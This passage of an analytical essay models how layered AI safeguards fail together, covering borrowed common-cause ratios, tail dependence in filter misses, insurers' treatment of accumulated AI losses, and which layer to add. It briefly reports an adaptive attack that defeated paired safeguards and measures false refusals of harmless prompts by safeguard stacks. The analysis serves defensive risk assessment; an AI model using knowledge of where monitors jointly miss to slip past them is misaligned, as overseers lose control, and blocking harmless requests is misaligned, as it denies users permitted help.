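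IEC describes the annex containing the checklist as a method for "hardware-related" common-cause failures. Some of the questions, such as whether different people maintain the two channels, have obvious counterparts in AI products. The questions about humidity have none, and none of the eight groups of questions covers training data. An AI company could write its own questions, but it would have no basis for assigning points to them until someone had measured how often safeguards fail together in many products with different scores.

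### Whether AI filters fit the assumptions

Common-cause models work best for groups of similar components. Rausand's list of standard assumptions includes that all components have the same failure rate and that every combination of a given size is equally likely to fail. The NRC likewise says that components in a common-cause group usually have similar missions, manufacturers, maintenance and environments. Two copies of a pump fit this description, but AI safeguard stacks often combine different kinds of layers on purpose. If one layer misses 10% of cases and another misses 1%, a β of 10% could mean that both miss the same 1% of cases or the same 0.1%, depending on which layer's miss rate the analyst multiplies by β. Using the 10% rate would imply that the weaker layer also misses every case the better layer misses.

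Different pairs of safeguards in one stack can also need different values of β. Haiku and Opus, two of the Claude judges that Yang tested, need a β of 0.46. The best-fitting β is zero for Opus and the rule layer, whose misses were close to independent, so an average of the two values would be wrong for both pairs.

The ratio of joint to solo misses, β, also has to stay stable when someone changes a component. Yang in effect tested this by adding a set of cloud-computing rules to the rule layer. With requests for human review counted as misses, the layer's solo miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%. A β estimated before the update would have predicted that the number of actions missed by both the rules and all three Claude judges would also fall by a fifth. That number did not change, because each action the new rules caught had already been caught by at least one judge.

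Failure also means something different for a filter than for a pump. A broken pump stays broken until somebody repairs it, but a filter that misses one request may block the next, so its failures depend on who is using the product. Two filters might share most of their misses on requests from teenagers who write in new slang but very few on requests from everyone else, so a single β would not describe either group accurately.

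AI products also lack failure records comparable to those behind the nuclear ratios. The ratios draw on 15 years of standardized data from many reactors, and even in that data, a quarter of the causal entries are too uncertain to use.

### What an incident log would have to record

Most incident logs would be useless for estimating these ratios because they contain only harms that reached someone. With three layers in series, every logged harm got past all three, so the estimate of α₃ would always be 1. Nuclear plant operators find single failures through routine tests. An AI operator has to find them through shadow verdicts, by recording cases in which one filter missed a harmful request and another caught it.

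Besides the verdicts, settings and versions that any paired test needs, the log should record:

- How the team found each case. User complaints, random samples and audits that start from one filter's misses all produce different proportions of single and joint failures.
- How many requests the team sampled. With that number, analysts can count joint misses directly and may not need a ratio.
- Whether a link in the design explains the joint miss. Hauge and colleagues describe several emergency valves that closed too slowly during a fire. It looked like a typical common-cause failure until investigators found that all the valves drew power from one recently overhauled hydraulic unit. Such a unit belongs in the diagram as a component of its own.
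- Every cause that contributed. Wishart and colleagues suggest dividing an event between causes, for example half to wear and half to the maintenance that should have caught it. A team could similarly divide a missed code word between the new slang and an overdue update of the training data.

Investigators should also examine a sample of single misses as thoroughly as joint ones. In the nuclear database, failures with an unknown cause include only 2 joint events but about 438 independent ones. Wishart and colleagues think analysts may spend more time investigating joint failures. If so, ratios by cause partly reflect the analysts' effort.

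The log also has to be long. The invented log has 200 events, and the exact 95% interval for its α₃ of 0.075 still runs from about 0.04 to 0.12. A log with 20 events would probably contain one or two triple misses, too few to estimate α₃ well.

### When a borrowed β is worse than none

The table shows what an analyst would have predicted for Haiku and Opus from their solo miss rates of 10.5% and a β taken from elsewhere. The β of 30% is the highest value possible on an early checklist that Humphreys published in 1987.

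| Origin of β | β | Predicted joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0% | 1.1% |
| Nuclear pumps failing to start (Ma and colleagues) | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Top of the IEC 61508 range | 10% | 2.0% |
| Fire dampers (Hauge and colleagues) | 20% | 2.8% |
| Top of Humphreys' range | 30% | 3.7% |
| Fitted to the judges' own results | 46% | 5.2% |

Every value borrowed from reliability engineering predicts joint misses better than assuming independence does, but all of them predict too few. The ratio for pumps is barely better than the independence assumption, and even the highest value in IEC 61508 predicts less than half of the joint misses that Yang observed.

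An analyst who used no β and assumed only that the judges were not negatively dependent would have reported a joint miss rate between 1.1% and 10.5%. That range is wide, but it contains the true rate. Reporting "2.0%, using the most cautious value in an international standard" would be worse, because it sounds like evidence but is wrong by a factor of more than two. A borrowed β can also overestimate joint failures. A value of 10% would predict a joint miss rate of about 2.2% for Opus and the rule layer, compared with the 1.3% that Yang measured, and might lead an operator to reject the better combination.

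Borrowing a ratio is easier to defend when it comes from the same kinds of layer, judging a similar mix of requests, and when the analyst also shows the result for higher and lower values. Few operators have such a ratio today, but those without one can still use the formula to find how large β could be before the stack misses its target. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests and the operator wants no more than 0.1% to get past both, β has to be below about 9%. This means the second filter has to catch at least nine in ten of the requests that the first one misses, whereas Opus caught only about half of the actions that Haiku missed.

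The operator can test that requirement directly by running the second filter on just 300 of the first filter's misses, though collecting them takes about 30,000 harmful requests. If the second filter misses many more than 30 of the 300, the pair does not meet the target, regardless of the β recommended in a handbook.

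## Estimating bad days, when layers fail for many users at once

Over a year, a second filter may catch nine in ten of the requests that the first one misses. On a day when a faulty update reaches both filters, the second may catch far fewer. One such day has little effect on the yearly miss rate, but it could harm 50,000 users when the support team can help only 100 a day. Banks and insurers have long had to estimate losses that happen together, and some of their methods also work for AI safeguards.

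### One faulty release a year

Suppose the users of an image app make a million risky requests a day, and one in 10,000 gets past every layer. That gives an average of 100 harms a day. If the requests are independent, the count stays close to 100, and the worst day in a thousand has about 130.

Now suppose that on one day in 365, a faulty release raises the rate to 5%. That day brings 50,000 harms. Unlike the hard requests that can act as shocks in the binomial failure rate model, the release is a common shock, an event that weakens several layers for many users at the same time. The average rate is

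mean rate = (1 − s) × ordinary rate + s × shock rate

where s is the share of days with a shock. The average comes to (364 × 100 + 50,000) ÷ 365, or about 237 harms a day. The mean has little more than doubled, while the worst day in a thousand has gone from about 130 harms to 50,000. An analyst who knew only the average rate, and treated requests as independent, would expect about 286 harms on the worst day in a thousand.

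In this example, 58% of the year's harms happen on one day. A team that audited requests on any of the other 364 days would measure a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is correct for those days but less than half the yearly average. The correlation between requests also gives little warning, because across the year it is only 0.03 for the outcomes of two requests made on the same day. But with a million requests a day, the design-effect formula shows that a single day's requests provide only as much information about the yearly rate as 35 independent ones.

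Layers that fail together on bad days can still look independent in a test. Suppose the app has two filters that each miss 1% of risky requests on an ordinary day, and the faulty release raises both miss rates to 22.4%. If the filters miss independently of each other within each day, their joint miss rate is 1 in 10,000 on ordinary days and 5% on the faulty one. A paired test on any one day would find no correlation. Over the year, each filter misses 1.06% of requests, and multiplying those rates predicts an average of 112 harms a day, when the actual average is 237. If the release had weakened only one filter, the joint miss rate that day would have been 0.224%, causing about 2,200 harms.

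### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Financial firms describe bad days with two measures. The 99% value at risk is the smallest number that losses exceed on no more than 1% of days. The 99% expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 1% of days. The table gives both for the image app.

| Harms a day | No faulty releases | One faulty day a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 237 |
| 99% value at risk | 124 | 125 |
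| 99.9% value at risk | 132 | about 50,000 |
| 99% expected shortfall | 128 | about 13,800 |
| 99.9% expected shortfall | 135 | about 50,200 |

The 99% value at risk hardly changes, because the faulty day is rarer than one in a hundred. It would be the same if the release caused a million harms instead of 50,000. Expected shortfall does change, because it averages harms over the worst 1% of days. That is 3.65 days a year, made up of the faulty day and 2.65 of the busiest ordinary ones, so the average is (50,000 + 2.65 × 129) ÷ 3.65, or about 13,800 harms a day.

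Value at risk for several products together can also exceed the sum of their separate values at risk. Suppose a company runs four such apps, each with one faulty day a year, independent of the others. Each app has a 99% value at risk of 125, so the four figures add up to 500. But at least one of the four has its faulty release on 1.09% of days, so the 99% value at risk for all four together is about 50,000, a hundred times that sum. The expected shortfall for the total can never exceed the sum of the separate expected shortfalls.

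Expected shortfall has the drawback of requiring an estimate of how bad the bad day would be. If the true rate after a faulty release were 10% rather than 5%, the 99% expected shortfall would roughly double. Either measure is also hard to interpret without its level and period, since the worst 1% of days differs from the worst 1% of weeks.

### Copulas

The example has only one kind of bad day, but real layers have many days that are slightly worse than usual and a few that are much worse. The analyst needs to know whether one layer's worst days are also another's.

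Take a year of daily miss rates for two filters and replace each rate by its rank, written as a share of days. A day ranked 0.99 for filter A is worse than 99% of A's days. A copula is the joint distribution of the two ranks. It leaves out how high the miss rates are and keeps only how they go together. If F and G are the separate distributions of the two miss rates X and Y, the copula C connects them:

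P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y))

This lets the analyst model each layer separately and then choose how to join them. In *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (2010) explain that ordinary correlation is a natural measure for normally distributed risks and some closely related ones, and warn against assuming that its properties hold for other risks. They also explain that the separate distributions and a correlation are not enough to determine the joint distribution. The choice of how to join the layers matters because two pairs of filters can have the same daily miss rates and the same correlation, while one pair has its worst days together far more often.

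The upper tail-dependence coefficient measures this. Write U and V for the two ranks. Then

λ = the limit, as u approaches 1, of P(V > u | U > u)

In words, it is the chance that V is above its u-quantile, given that U is above its own, for ever more extreme days.

### Why the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence

The Gaussian copula is what remains when someone draws pairs from a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ and keeps only their ranks. Suppose X has a high value x. Y is then normal with mean ρx and standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). To be as extreme as X, it has to exceed that mean by

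(x − ρx) ÷ √(1 − ρ²) = x√((1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ))

standard deviations. For ρ = 0.5 this is 0.58x. It keeps growing as x grows, so the chance that Y keeps up with X falls to zero. The coefficient λ is twice the limit of that chance, so it is zero for every correlation below 1, even 0.99.

A t copula begins with the same two normal variables but divides both by one shared random number, which is occasionally close to zero. When that happens, both variables become extreme together, much as both filters do after a faulty release. A setting called the degrees of freedom, ν, controls how often this happens, with low values making it more common. Under a t copula, the spread of Y grows in proportion to x, so the hurdle stops rising and settles at

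√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ))

With ρ = 0.5 and ν = 4, the threshold is 1.29. A t variable with five degrees of freedom exceeds it 12.7% of the time, and doubling that gives λ ≈ 0.25.

The next table shows how often filter B has one of its worst days when filter A does. The last column is the faulty-release example, with small day-to-day changes in each filter's miss rate that are unrelated to the other's.

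| Worst days | Independent | Gaussian, ρ = 0.5 | t, ρ = 0.5, ν = 4 | Faulty release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% | 10% |
| Worst 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 28% |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 37% |
| Limit (λ) | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0 |

Under the t copula, both filters have one of their worst 0.1% of days on the same day about once in ten years. Under the Gaussian copula this happens once in 50 years, and under independence once in 2,700 years.

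Extreme days can be dependent even when λ is zero. The Gaussian copula has a λ of zero, yet at the 1% level it makes joint bad days 13 times as common as they would be under independence. The last column, which describes the app with 50,000 harms in a day, also has a λ of zero. Both filters are always bad on faulty days, but λ depends only on whether their very worst days coincide, and which faulty day is worst for A is unrelated to which is worst for B. An analyst should therefore report the conditional probability at a stated level, such as the worst 1% of days, rather than λ alone.

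### The dispute over Li's credit model

The standard warning about the Gaussian copula comes from credit markets. David Li, a banker, used it to model how likely a group of companies was to default on their debts in quick succession. By 2005, when the Wall Street Journal explained the model to general readers, it had helped the credit derivatives market grow into the trillions of dollars. After the crash, Salmon (2009) wrote in the Wired article *Recipe for Disaster* that it was the formula that killed Wall Street and that its users had largely ignored warnings about its limits. Li himself had given some of those warnings, according to *Canada's contribution to the financial crisis* in Maclean's.

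MacKenzie and Spears (2013) borrowed the phrase as the title of a more complicated account, *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, based partly on 114 interviews with people in the market. They studied how investment banks used these models in their daily work, and argued that such models help separate organisations coordinate. A bank can have good reason to use the same model as everyone else even if its staff doubt it.

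The mathematical criticism is sound, since a Gaussian copula underestimates how often the most extreme joint losses occur if the real losses have tail dependence. But a different copula would not have fixed a calculation whose correlations came from unusually quiet years. An AI operator can make either mistake. Fitting a t copula to twelve months of data without a faulty release won't show how such a release affects the safeguards.

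### A yes-or-no miss has no tail

None of this applies directly to a table of misses. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful requests, and each request scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Every quantile above the 90th percentile is then 1, and no request can score more than 1. As u approaches 1, no score exceeds the u-quantile, so λ is undefined. Ranks don't help, because all the misses tie, and many different copulas fit the same table equally well. For two layers judging single cases, each layer's miss rate and the joint miss rate describe the dependence completely.

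Tail methods need a quantity that can be more or less extreme. Two are available for most products, and they answer different questions.

Daily miss rates show whether the layers' miss rates rise on the same days, while classifier scores show whether the harmful requests that one filter scores as safest also get safe scores from another. A filter misses a harmful request when it scores the request as safer than some threshold. Suppose an operator tightens two filters so that each misses 1% of harmful requests instead of 5%. If the filters are independent, the joint miss rate falls from 0.25% to 0.01%, a factor of 25. If their scores follow the Gaussian copula in the table, it falls from 1.2% to 0.13%, a factor of about nine. Under the t copula, it falls from 1.7% to 0.29%, a factor of about six. Tail dependence in the scores therefore limits how much an operator can gain by making every filter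 stricter.

Scores from an ordinary day contain no information about faulty releases, however many requests the operator scores.

### Estimating it from a product's history

To estimate how often layers have bad days together, an analyst could proceed as follows:

1. Run a fixed set of harmful requests through every layer every day, and record each layer's miss rate. If the set changed daily, a batch with many hard requests would raise every layer's rate at once and look like a shared fault.
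2. Keep a second series from live traffic, because a fixed set cannot show a change in what users ask for. This series is noisy. With 1,000 labelled harmful requests a day and a true miss rate of 1%, chance alone moves the count between about 4 and 17, so small samples mostly rank the days by luck.
3. Rank the days separately for each major version. If a new model halved a filter's miss rate in July, a single ranking would put nearly all the worst days before July.
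4. For the worst 10%, 5% and 1% of A's days, find the share that were also among B's worst. Count consecutive bad days with one cause as a single episode, since they are not separate pieces of evidence.
5. Give an exact interval for each share, and compare it with what independence and the two copulas predict.
6. Add scenarios for shocks that the history doesn't contain.

Two years of records include about seven days in A's worst 1%. Suppose two of those seven were also among B's worst days. The estimate is then 29%, which matches the t copula, but the exact 95% interval runs from 4% to 71% and so also includes the Gaussian copula's 13%. Using the worst 5% instead gives 36 days. If B was also bad on ten of them, the interval is 14% to 45%, which still includes the values predicted by both copulas. Telling 13% from 29% reliably would take about 40 days from the worst 1%, or roughly eleven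 years of records, and no AI product stays the same for that long.

Even the long price records of financial markets can fail to show how often extremes occur together. Malevergne and Sornette found in *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* that most pairs of currencies and of major stocks were compatible with a Gaussian copula, but they could not rule out a t copula with enough degrees of freedom. For highly correlated assets, the Gaussian copula could leave out tail dependence as large as 0.6, so someone who trusted it might miss three in five joint extremes.

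Calculating an ordinary correlation from only the extreme days makes the problem worse. *Tail Dependence of Factor Models* points out that this correlation changes with the choice of days even if the underlying dependence is constant. For two normal variables with a correlation of 0.5, the correlation is only 0.18 on the days when the first is in its worst 1%. If the analyst also includes the first variable's best 1% of days, it rises to 0.84. An operator might conclude from the first figure that the layers fail more independently under stress, and from the second that they fail together, even though the underlying dependence is the same.

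The frequency of shocks is just as hard to estimate. An operator who has seen one faulty day in a year can be 95% confident only that such days make up between 0.007% and 1.5% of all days. If each faulty day brings 50,000 harms, the long-run average could be anywhere from about 103 to 860 harms a day. Even after a year with no faulty days, the true rate could be as high as three a year, which would mean an average of about 500 harms a day. Faults that the team caught before launch, or that hit only one layer, can add some evidence if the log records them separately from full shocks.

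It is easier to find out how bad a shock would be, because testers can cause one on purpose. They can copy the product into a test environment, switch off the configuration service that several layers share, and run the harmful requests again. If the joint miss rate rises to 5%, the operator knows how severe that particular bad day would be before it happens. The operator still has to estimate how long it would last, because the same fault causes about 2,100 harms if someone reverses it within an hour and 150,000 if it runs through a three-day weekend.

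For most products, a realistic estimate of bad days is therefore a short list of scenarios, each with a measured miss rate, a guessed frequency and a range of durations. A fitted copula can be a useful check on the milder days, but I don't expect it to predict the worst.

### When the output is public

So far every harm has counted the same, but harms can also vary in size when the stack includes a sharing control. A degrading picture does much more harm if it reaches the whole school than if only its maker sees it.

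Suppose 100 harmful pictures get through the image app's filters on an ordinary day. The sharing control keeps 98% of them private, and five people see each of the other two. If a fault makes every new picture public, 200 people see each one. The table counts views by other people, again with invented numbers.

| Views a day | Filters working normally | Filters weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing control working | 10 | 5,000 |
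| All pictures public | 20,000 | 10,000,000 |

If the two faults happened on separate days, they would cause a total of 25,000 views. On the same day they would cause ten million, because their effects multiply: 500 times as many pictures, 50 times the chance that a picture reaches others, and 40 times the audience. A joint miss rate includes the first two factors but not audience size, so an operator whose product publishes by default, as Grok did when it posted altered photographs in public replies on X, has to estimate that as well.

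The average number of views per picture can mislead, just as the average day can. If a few pictures get most of the views, two days with the same number of public pictures may differ enormously in harm, so expected shortfall should be calculated from views rather than pictures. Reversing the release stops new pictures but doesn't remove copies people have already saved.

### How insurers treat accumulated AI losses

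An insurer with thousands of customers who use AI has the same problem as the image app, with policyholders in place of requests. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list independence of losses among six conditions for insurability, because premiums can cover claims predictably only if the claims don't all arrive together. They compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The clearest new problem they found was that many businesses depend on a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products, so one failure could lead to claims from many policyholders at once. Their comparison uses insurers' public descriptions, so it shows what insurers advertise rather than what they would pay.

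Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, uses his remark to explain why so little cover is available to the largest AI companies.

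The industry has responded in part by writing scenarios. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, drew up a list that includes both a systemic failure of automated vehicles and a person's self-harm or suicide after talking to a chatbot. Two scenarios in which many separate losses add up, one for liability and one for property, are marked as removed.

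The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members in mid-2025 and received 144 responses, almost all from underwriters. Respondents expressed only modest concern. But the association had no claims data, many respondents found the questions hard to answer, and it could report on just four of its 65 scenarios, none of them about chatbots and self-harm. The survey is decent evidence of underwriters' opinions in 2025 but very weak evidence about the size of a bad day. Lloyd's already collects data on accumulated exposure for cyber risks, where the market has more experience, and did so again in 2026.

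Other insurers have moved to exclude the risk. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which summarises a Financial Times story. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims from any use of AI. Verisk, whose policy forms many American insurers use, wrote standard exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. They define generative AI as any system that learns from data and can create text, images, audio, video or code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That definition would include both a teen chatbot and an image app.

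Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of these forms. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI under a company's general liability policy. A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products. An insurer has to adopt a form and add it to a customer's policy before it takes effect, so the forms' existence doesn't show how many companies have lost cover. Jergler reported that, as of July, nobody would know how widely insurers were using them until policies came up for renewal.

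CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a report in The Information that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. But John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

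A few insurers sell dedicated cover instead. Mosaic and Munich Re offer AI developers up to 15 million euros or dollars of cover against defined performance failures (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). CSIS gives limits of up to $25 million at Armilla and up to $50 million at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and says OpenAI has reportedly obtained about $300 million in cover. Under Munich Re's scheme, the insurer and the customer agree on an accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays if the system does worse. Tail methods can use this trigger because it depends on a rate rather than a single miss.

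Claims from a bad day could exceed these limits. If one in ten of the 50,000 people harmed by the faulty release each claimed $20,000, the claims would total $100 million, twice the highest limit at the specialist insurers. Limits and exclusions leave the operator to bear the uncovered losses. Insurers can use either without estimating tail dependence, because a limit caps their loss under each policy whatever the copula, and an exclusion aims to remove the loss altogether.

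Insurers would struggle to make a better estimate from current AI tests. According to Global Reinsurance, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned that these tests don't assess whether failures in widely used models could be correlated across many insured companies. An operator with paired results and a record of past releases could have better evidence about its own product than its insurer has.

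The size of the accumulated risk is disputed. Allianz's *AI Risk*, from July 2026, says that the number of clearly confirmed AI losses is still limited and that claims data alone would not put AI among the main causes of loss. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that specialists at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter argue that AI by itself doesn't create the single points of failure that catastrophe models usually identify, although they expect it to make cyber incidents more frequent and more severe.

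CSIS cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as a case of one software fault hitting many companies at once. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* cites an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025, with estimated losses of $5 billion to $15 billion. Both show that shared technology can produce losses on that scale, but they were outages, which customers notice at once. A release that weakened two content filters would leave the product running normally and might do harm for days before anyone checked the miss rates.

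## Deciding which layer to add, change or separate

Once an operator has estimated how often the layers fail together, on ordinary days and on bad ones, the estimate can guide the choice of what to change. A new or improved layer is worth the joint misses it removes:

joint misses removed = current joint misses × share of them that the layer would newly catch

The layer's miss rate when used alone is a poor guide to this number, because the extra cases a better layer catches may all be ones that another layer already stops.

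### Adding a layer to three judges

Yang tested several additional layers on the 560 harmful agent actions. Four AI judges can form four stacks of three. Yang added a layer to each stack and counted the actions it caught that all three judges had missed. Under the strict scoring rule, which counts a request for human review as a miss, the four stacks had 98 joint misses in total before the addition. All four judges missed the same 19 actions, which account for 76 of the 98 because each counts once in every stack.

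| Layer added | Its solo miss rate | Joint misses it caught, out of 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rule layer with extra cloud-computing rules | 11.1% | 86 |
| The fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| List of 50 banned patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

A layer's solo miss rate can be a misleading guide to how much it would help an existing stack. The stack of three Claude judges missed 32 actions. Adding GPT-5.5, which misses 9.8% of actions alone, reduced that to 19. Adding the rule layer instead, which misses 13.9% alone, reduced it to 4.

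The extra rules caught no new joint misses, because the judges already caught the actions that those rules newly blocked. The test used only one set of extra rules, and Yang warns against concluding that extra rules are always redundant. They might also help when a faulty update weakens the judges, a case the test did not cover.

The rule layer's lead depends on whether requests for human review count as catches. If they do, the rule layer caught 31 joint misses and the fourth judge caught 21. On an earlier set of verdicts from the same kinds of judge, the fourth judge was slightly ahead, 22 to 20. An operator with enough staff to act on every review request might therefore gain much less from a rule layer.

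The rule layer also had an advantage on two of the three collections, because its developers had tuned it on one and patched it using cases from a second. It missed only about 6% of harmful actions in each. On the third, which covers cloud services and other areas its rules were not written for, it missed 52.9%. Even a fully independent layer with that miss rate would leave more than half of the joint misses in place, so a new layer also needs to recognise the cases the others miss. When Yang compared pairs of layers under the strict rule, pairs with the rule layer beat pairs of judges in all 12 comparisons on the second collection, but in only one of 12 on the third.

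An attacker who adapts can also cancel the benefit of combining safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards on Vicuna, with each pair assembled as one pipeline. No pair let through fewer harmful answers than its better safeguard did alone. The best pair failed on 65.7% of attempts, compared with 64.7% for its better safeguard alone.

The easiest first test of a candidate layer is to run it on cases that the current stack misses. If it catches 20 out of 30, the exact 95% interval for its catch rate on such cases is 47% to 83%, which is often precise enough to choose between candidates. If the developers used those 30 cases to build the candidate, the measured catch rate will be too high. The operator still has to test the full stack afterwards, since layers can interfere with one another.

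### When the age gate is the common cause

In the invented image app, almost all the harm comes from minors whom the age gate mistakes for adults. These minors get a looser filter, a looser sharing control and no protective mode. The table shows the recalculated probability of harm after several possible changes.

| Change | Changed layer's overall miss rate | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0405 |
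| Protective mode never misses for minors the gate identifies | 19% to 10% | 0.0400 |
| Age gate misses half as many minors | 10% to 5% | 0.0205 |
| Filter uses its teen setting for everyone | 14% to 10% | 0.0085 |
| Sharing control uses its teen default for everyone | 12.5% to 5% | 0.0030 |
| Filter and sharing control both use teen settings for everyone | as above | 0.0010 |

If the filter's 10% miss rate applied to everyone, minors missed by the gate would contribute 0.10 × 1 × 0.10 × 0.80, or 0.0080, to the probability of harm. The other minors would still contribute 0.00045. The filter's overall miss rate would improve by four percentage points, and the probability of harm would fall by 79%. Perfecting the protective mode for identified minors would improve its miss rate by nine points but reduce the probability of harm by about 1%.

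These figures assume that the layers miss independently once the gate's result is known. Even if they don't, minors missed by the gate contribute between 0.030 and 0.050 before the change to the stricter filter and at most 0.010 after it, so the change removes at least 0.020. An analyst can sometimes be more certain about the value of a change than about the level of risk. The calculation does assume that the teen setting works as well on these minors' requests as on other minors' requests, which testers would need to check.

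Using the teen setting for everyone restricts what adults can do, and how much that matters depends on the content. Adults have no better claim than teenagers to a degrading fake picture of a real pupil, so that part of the filter needn't depend on age. They have a better claim to graphic fiction, so the operator could keep that part strict only for users whose age the gate can't determine confidently. If half of the minors whom the gate misses fall into this group, the probability of harm drops to 0.0245, which is half the reduction from making the filter strict for everyone.

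The operator could also give anyone of uncertain age the full teen version, as OpenAI has promised to do. In the invented app, moving half of the missed minors into the teen version would have the same effect as halving the gate's misses. But this default works only if uncertainty about age triggers it, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's test accounts stayed in the adult version after their users said they were 13. How much it helps also depends on what the teen version stops.

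Fowler argues that OpenAI should restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the teen version. That would protect teenagers who state their real age, but it would rely on the same age gate for everyone else, so it would change nothing for a teenager misclassified as an adult.

Sharing controls often depend on the gate too. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists several for Sora, its video app. Adults can't start direct messages with teenagers, and Sora doesn't recommend teenagers' accounts to adults. If the gate misclassifies a fifteen-year-old as an adult, the account may lose both protections, even though the messaging and recommendation systems are working correctly.

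A sharing control can use a different trigger. An image app could keep every new picture private until its maker chooses to publish it, and hold any picture of a recognisable real person for a further check. Neither rule requires knowing the maker's age. The first only prevents accidental or automatic publication, so it would do little to stop a pupil who wants classmates to see the picture. The second addresses that case, but the check must not rely on the same image classifier as the content filter, because one classification error could then defeat both.

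### Separating configuration and releases

Separating two layers can reduce joint misses without improving either layer. In the invented example of two filters that a shared configuration service sometimes switches off, the joint miss rate is 0.11%. If each filter has its own service, and the two services fail independently but as often as the shared one, the joint rate falls to about 0.012%. Each filter's solo miss rate stays at 1.1%, so a dashboard of solo rates would show no change.

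Running two services takes more work, and their settings can diverge. It would take less work to keep one service and have each filter use its own stored strict setting when the service doesn't respond. This would handle an outage, but if the service sent both filters the wrong setting, it would still weaken both.

Releases need similar treatment. In the example of a faulty release that causes 50,000 harms in a day, updating the filters on different days could confine the fault to one filter and reduce the harms to about 2,200. The operator could instead send the release to 5% of users first, which would reduce the harms to about 2,600 if a team caught the fault at the end of the first day. Both methods need someone to run the harmful test requests before the next step, because otherwise the fault would still reach the remaining filters or users, only later.

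### False alarms across the stack

A harmful request has to get past every layer, but any one layer can block a harmless request. If n layers have independent false-alarm rates f₁ to fₙ, then

share of harmless requests blocked = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

Five layers that each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests would together block 9.6% of them if their errors were independent. The total is lower when the layers wrongly block many of the same requests. Using more diverse layers to reduce joint misses therefore tends to increase false alarms.

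Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this with 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 prompts triggered a refusal from at least one of them, which gives a predicted false-refusal rate of 0.60 for the stack. That rate would have been 0.81 if the safeguards' refusals had been independent. The assembled stack refused 83 prompts, including 23 that had not been refused in any of the separate tests. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

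The stack refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts in a second set, taken from a benchmark for excessive refusals. The unprotected model refused 8% of the first set and 16% of the second. Both sets contain prompts likely to trigger a filter, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals.

An operator can use false-refusal rates to help decide which layer to remove. An added instruction that encourages refusal raised false refusals on the first set to 39%, the highest rate for any single safeguard. Under the main attack, the model with that instruction gave harmful answers on 75% of attempts, compared with 74% for the unprotected model. The guard model had a false-refusal rate of 26% and cut successful attacks to 3%. The instruction did reduce the success rate of a simpler attack, which added the same text to every request, from 32% to 13%. An operator worried mainly about casual misuse might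 still want the instruction, but would have to weigh that benefit against the false refusals.

Replacing a layer can also increase false alarms, which a comparison of misses alone would not show. In Yang's rerun, the older version of Sonnet missed far fewer harmful actions than the newer one, but it raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for the newer one. Yang had also changed how the cases were presented, so the version may not explain the whole difference.

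When harmful requests are rare, even a layer with a low false-alarm rate can block many more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose 1% of a million requests are harmful, the current layers miss 100 of them, and a new layer would catch 50 of those. If the new layer also blocks 2% of harmless requests, it blocks 19,800 of them, or about 400 for each harmful request it stops. That may be acceptable if the layer stops sexualised pictures of children and a false alarm means a user is asked to reword a prompt. It's harder to defend if the layer withholds health information from teenagers who need it.

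### Adults in teen mode and the cost of proving age

A stricter age gate puts more adults in the teen version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that "more than a few" adult subscribers were put there as OpenAI extended age prediction worldwide in early 2026. The evidence is complaints, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says that OpenAI's system classified about 12% of its roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 as adults, which would be some 12 million minors. The figure predates the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, and the system may have improved since.

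An operator needs both error rates to choose a threshold. Suppose a product has 100,000 minors and 900,000 adults, and its gate misses 12% of the minors and wrongly restricts 5% of the adults. A stricter threshold that missed 6% of the minors and wrongly restricted 10% of the adults would protect 6,000 more minors and wrongly restrict 45,000 more adults.

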